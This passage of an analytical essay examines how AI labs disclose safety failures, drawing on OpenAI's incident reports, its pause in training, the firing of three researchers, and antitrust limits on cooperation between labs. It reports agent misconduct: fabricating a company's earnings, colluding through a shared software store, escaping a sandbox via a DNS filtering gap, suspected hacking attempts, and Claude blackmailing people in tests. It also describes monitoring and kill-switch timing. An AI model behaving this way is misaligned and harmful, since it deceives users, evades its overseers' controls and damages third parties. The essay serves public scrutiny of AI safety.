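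In one of the six incidents, a model looked through public code for other people's leaked passwords to online services, failed to get the data it was searching for and then made up a company's earnings. In another, models in separate training exercises used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months. But Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025, so OpenAI may not have noticed that one for months.

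Four days after the announcement, another agent got out. 吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a Chinese news report, summarises OpenAI's technical account:

1. The agent was training on a search task. It had a built-in search tool, but also tried to reach a search engine directly and failed.
2. It then found a gap in the sandbox's filtering of DNS, the system that converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use.
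3. Through DNS, it sent questions to a public chatbot outside the sandbox.
4. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later.
5. OpenAI ended the training run after two and a half hours.

OpenAI published this on Friday 25 September, five business days after the incident and within its own deadline. It also announced that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, so the pause must have begun on the day of the incident.

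The details let outsiders compare what OpenAI did with what it had promised. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a rule that staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alarms is false. If the rule applied here, they took about five times as long as it allows. TechSpot reported in the headline of *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) that the "kill switch failed".

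OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes what has changed since the pause. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains these models without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has still reached the internet, the work stops automatically. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

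Any lab that trains agents could use the September report to check whether its own sandboxes have the same gap, and after the message-board incident it has reason to check shared software stores as well. These are ordinary security fixes that would not make its models more capable. Rivals learned more about the competition from the pause itself, which showed that OpenAI's best models had stopped improving for a while. They had also read in August that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

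OpenAI may not have disclosed everything. Kahn notes that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. He adds that OpenAI did not reply to questions about this. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Transluce also thought OpenAI's agents had tried to break into a US Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when the article was published.

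### Reasons to keep quiet

A lab that reports a failure can attract blame that a silent competitor avoids. Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people, or contacted the authorities about a user's wrongdoing. A reader of the essay *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that news articles then vilified Claude, and that Anthropic was being punished for its openness. Another reader replied that Anthropic had seemed to present contacting the authorities as a desirable feature. But Anthropic's document had listed this behaviour among "concerning extremes", so people can misread even a fairly clear description of a fault.

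Lawyers also have reasons to advise labs not to report failures. If a lab's AI agent damages another company's systems, that company could use the lab's report as evidence in court. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, warn that releasing records of how AI systems behave in use may expose companies to liability. They suggest legal protection for companies that give outside researchers access.

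Disclosures can lead to new laws too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an August 2026 article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, describes US lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents. Such a law would presumably also apply to labs that disclose nothing, so it wouldn't particularly disadvantage the more open ones. A lab that publishes first may also get more say in the rules. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its reports would inform shared standards and regulations.

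The law already requires some disclosure, though much less than for robotaxi crashes. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers of the largest models to report certain critical incidents to the state, but the reports are confidential, so other labs aren't warned. OpenAI has published a document explaining how its practices fit the act and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI.

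### Whether disclosure has cost the labs anything

There is no public evidence that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic has lost customers, staff or investment by reporting a safety failure. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September 2026, several weeks after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because use of Astra was straining its computers. OpenAI might have had even more customers without the disclosures, but they clearly hadn't deterred most people.

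Siddiqui also mentions resignations at OpenAI, but doesn't connect them to the company's decision to publish. An employee could have left because of the incidents themselves, and would then have been just as worried if OpenAI had kept them secret.

The large costs OpenAI reports come from its safeguards. It wrote in August that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as running it. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, OpenAI also says that its pause hurt its competitive position.

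A secretive lab with the same problem would have to pay for the same safeguards or risk going without them. Disclosing the problem makes it harder to go without safeguards, because regulators and journalists will ask what the lab has fixed. Openness could therefore indirectly cost the lab money, but it benefits everyone else.

Labs may also choose to publish mainly the failures that do them little harm. If so, the lack of visible damage is weak evidence of what would happen if they disclosed the rest.

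### The case that labs hoard safety research

*On closed-door AI safety research* argues that labs may keep useful safety work to themselves for commercial reasons, which it calls "safety hoarding". A lab might want to be the only one that corporate customers consider safe, or to be ready before its rivals when regulations tighten. It might also hide a technique it considers too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the lab wasn't using it.

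The author is confident that labs keep some safety research internal but is much less sure why, and calls parts of the essay speculative. Researchers may not have time to write everything up, and publishing some safety work would help people misuse a model or make a competitor's model more capable. The author thinks harmless explanations such as lack of time probably account for most of what labs leave unpublished.

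Current and former staff give differing accounts of how freely labs publish safety research. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research on the most serious risks is published, but added that other employees might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI employee, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to those risks. Two Anthropic researchers described considerable freedom to publish, limited mainly by the effort involved.

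The essay's best evidence of a commercial motive comes from the self-driving car industry. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who work in it and found that they considered safety knowledge a competitive advantage. One called data "the new gold". At AI labs, the clearest sign of this motive is DeepMind's reported reluctance to publish work that reflects badly on Gemini.

A reader raised a good objection to the idea that labs hoard research to win customers. A business will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files but has little reason to pay extra for a slightly lower risk of global catastrophe, since everyone shares that risk, so labs should be more tempted to hide techniques that make models reliable than research on the worst dangers. But one technique can serve both purposes. Stopping reward hacking, for example, makes a model safer and a better product, so a lab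 that finds a way to do it has a strong reason to keep the method to itself.

Strauss and colleagues collected generative-AI papers published by five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and used a language model to pick out those about safety and reliability. They found 383 from the companies, about 18% of the companies' generative-AI papers, and 795 from the universities, about 13% of theirs. So the companies don't seem to publish unusually little about safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for their safety and reliability papers than any of the universities did.

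Companies increasingly publish on testing and alignment, which they can study before a model's release, and less on how models treat different groups of people. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes issues in real use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have an incentive to play down problems with products they already sell.

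But the figure was only 6% for the universities, which have no products to protect. They do lack data on how people use the models, which the companies have and seldom share. The study also can't show whether a company hid research or never did it. It left out system cards, the long documents released with new models, in which labs often describe the models' failures. The period it covers ended more than a year before OpenAI began its incident reports.

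### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

A lab can publish many of its failures and still restrict what its employees tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026, about three weeks after introducing its reporting policy, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press covers both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

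OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

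Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A lab has legitimate secrets, including security holes it hasn't fixed. But an outside evaluator can do little with only the information a company has decided to publish.

OpenAI's reporting policy lets employees who want to disclose an incident appeal to senior leaders if their colleagues overrule them. Those leaders also work for OpenAI, so the company keeps the final decision on whether to publish.

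### What rivals may agree with one another

Antitrust law may limit how closely labs can cooperate. In the United States, it prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A lab that decides by itself to publish a report or pause its training has made no agreement. But if four labs privately agree to delay their next models, their customers have fewer products to choose from, as they would if four airlines agreed to run fewer flights. Such an agreement might be illegal even if the labs had good intentions.

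In 2026 the leading labs moved closer to acting together. Axios reports that they all signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "collective action among frontier labs", combined with government measures.

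On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for an AI slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Competitors can use public statements to signal their plans to one another, but executives may also say similar things because they share the same worries. American courts usually want more evidence of an agreement than similar behaviour.

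Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue and published their answers in *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, who could tell labs which conversations are legally safe without allowing them to limit competition.

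In March 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to privately share information about threats and vulnerabilities. *On closed-door AI safety research* welcomes this, but notes that the public description doesn't seem to cover ways of fixing the problems. The author later conceded that outsiders can't tell how the agreement is enforced because its full text is unpublished.

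A lab that tells a rival about a gap in DNS filtering should face little legal risk, since the information doesn't affect prices or release dates. Telling a rival when its next model will finish training is riskier, but labs would need to know roughly when each other's models will finish to check whether everyone was keeping to a slowdown. They could avoid some of the difficulty by publishing such information. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time, and hopes this will help establish a common measure of progress. Rivals could then follow OpenAI's progress without meeting privately, but only up to the latest model it chose to include.
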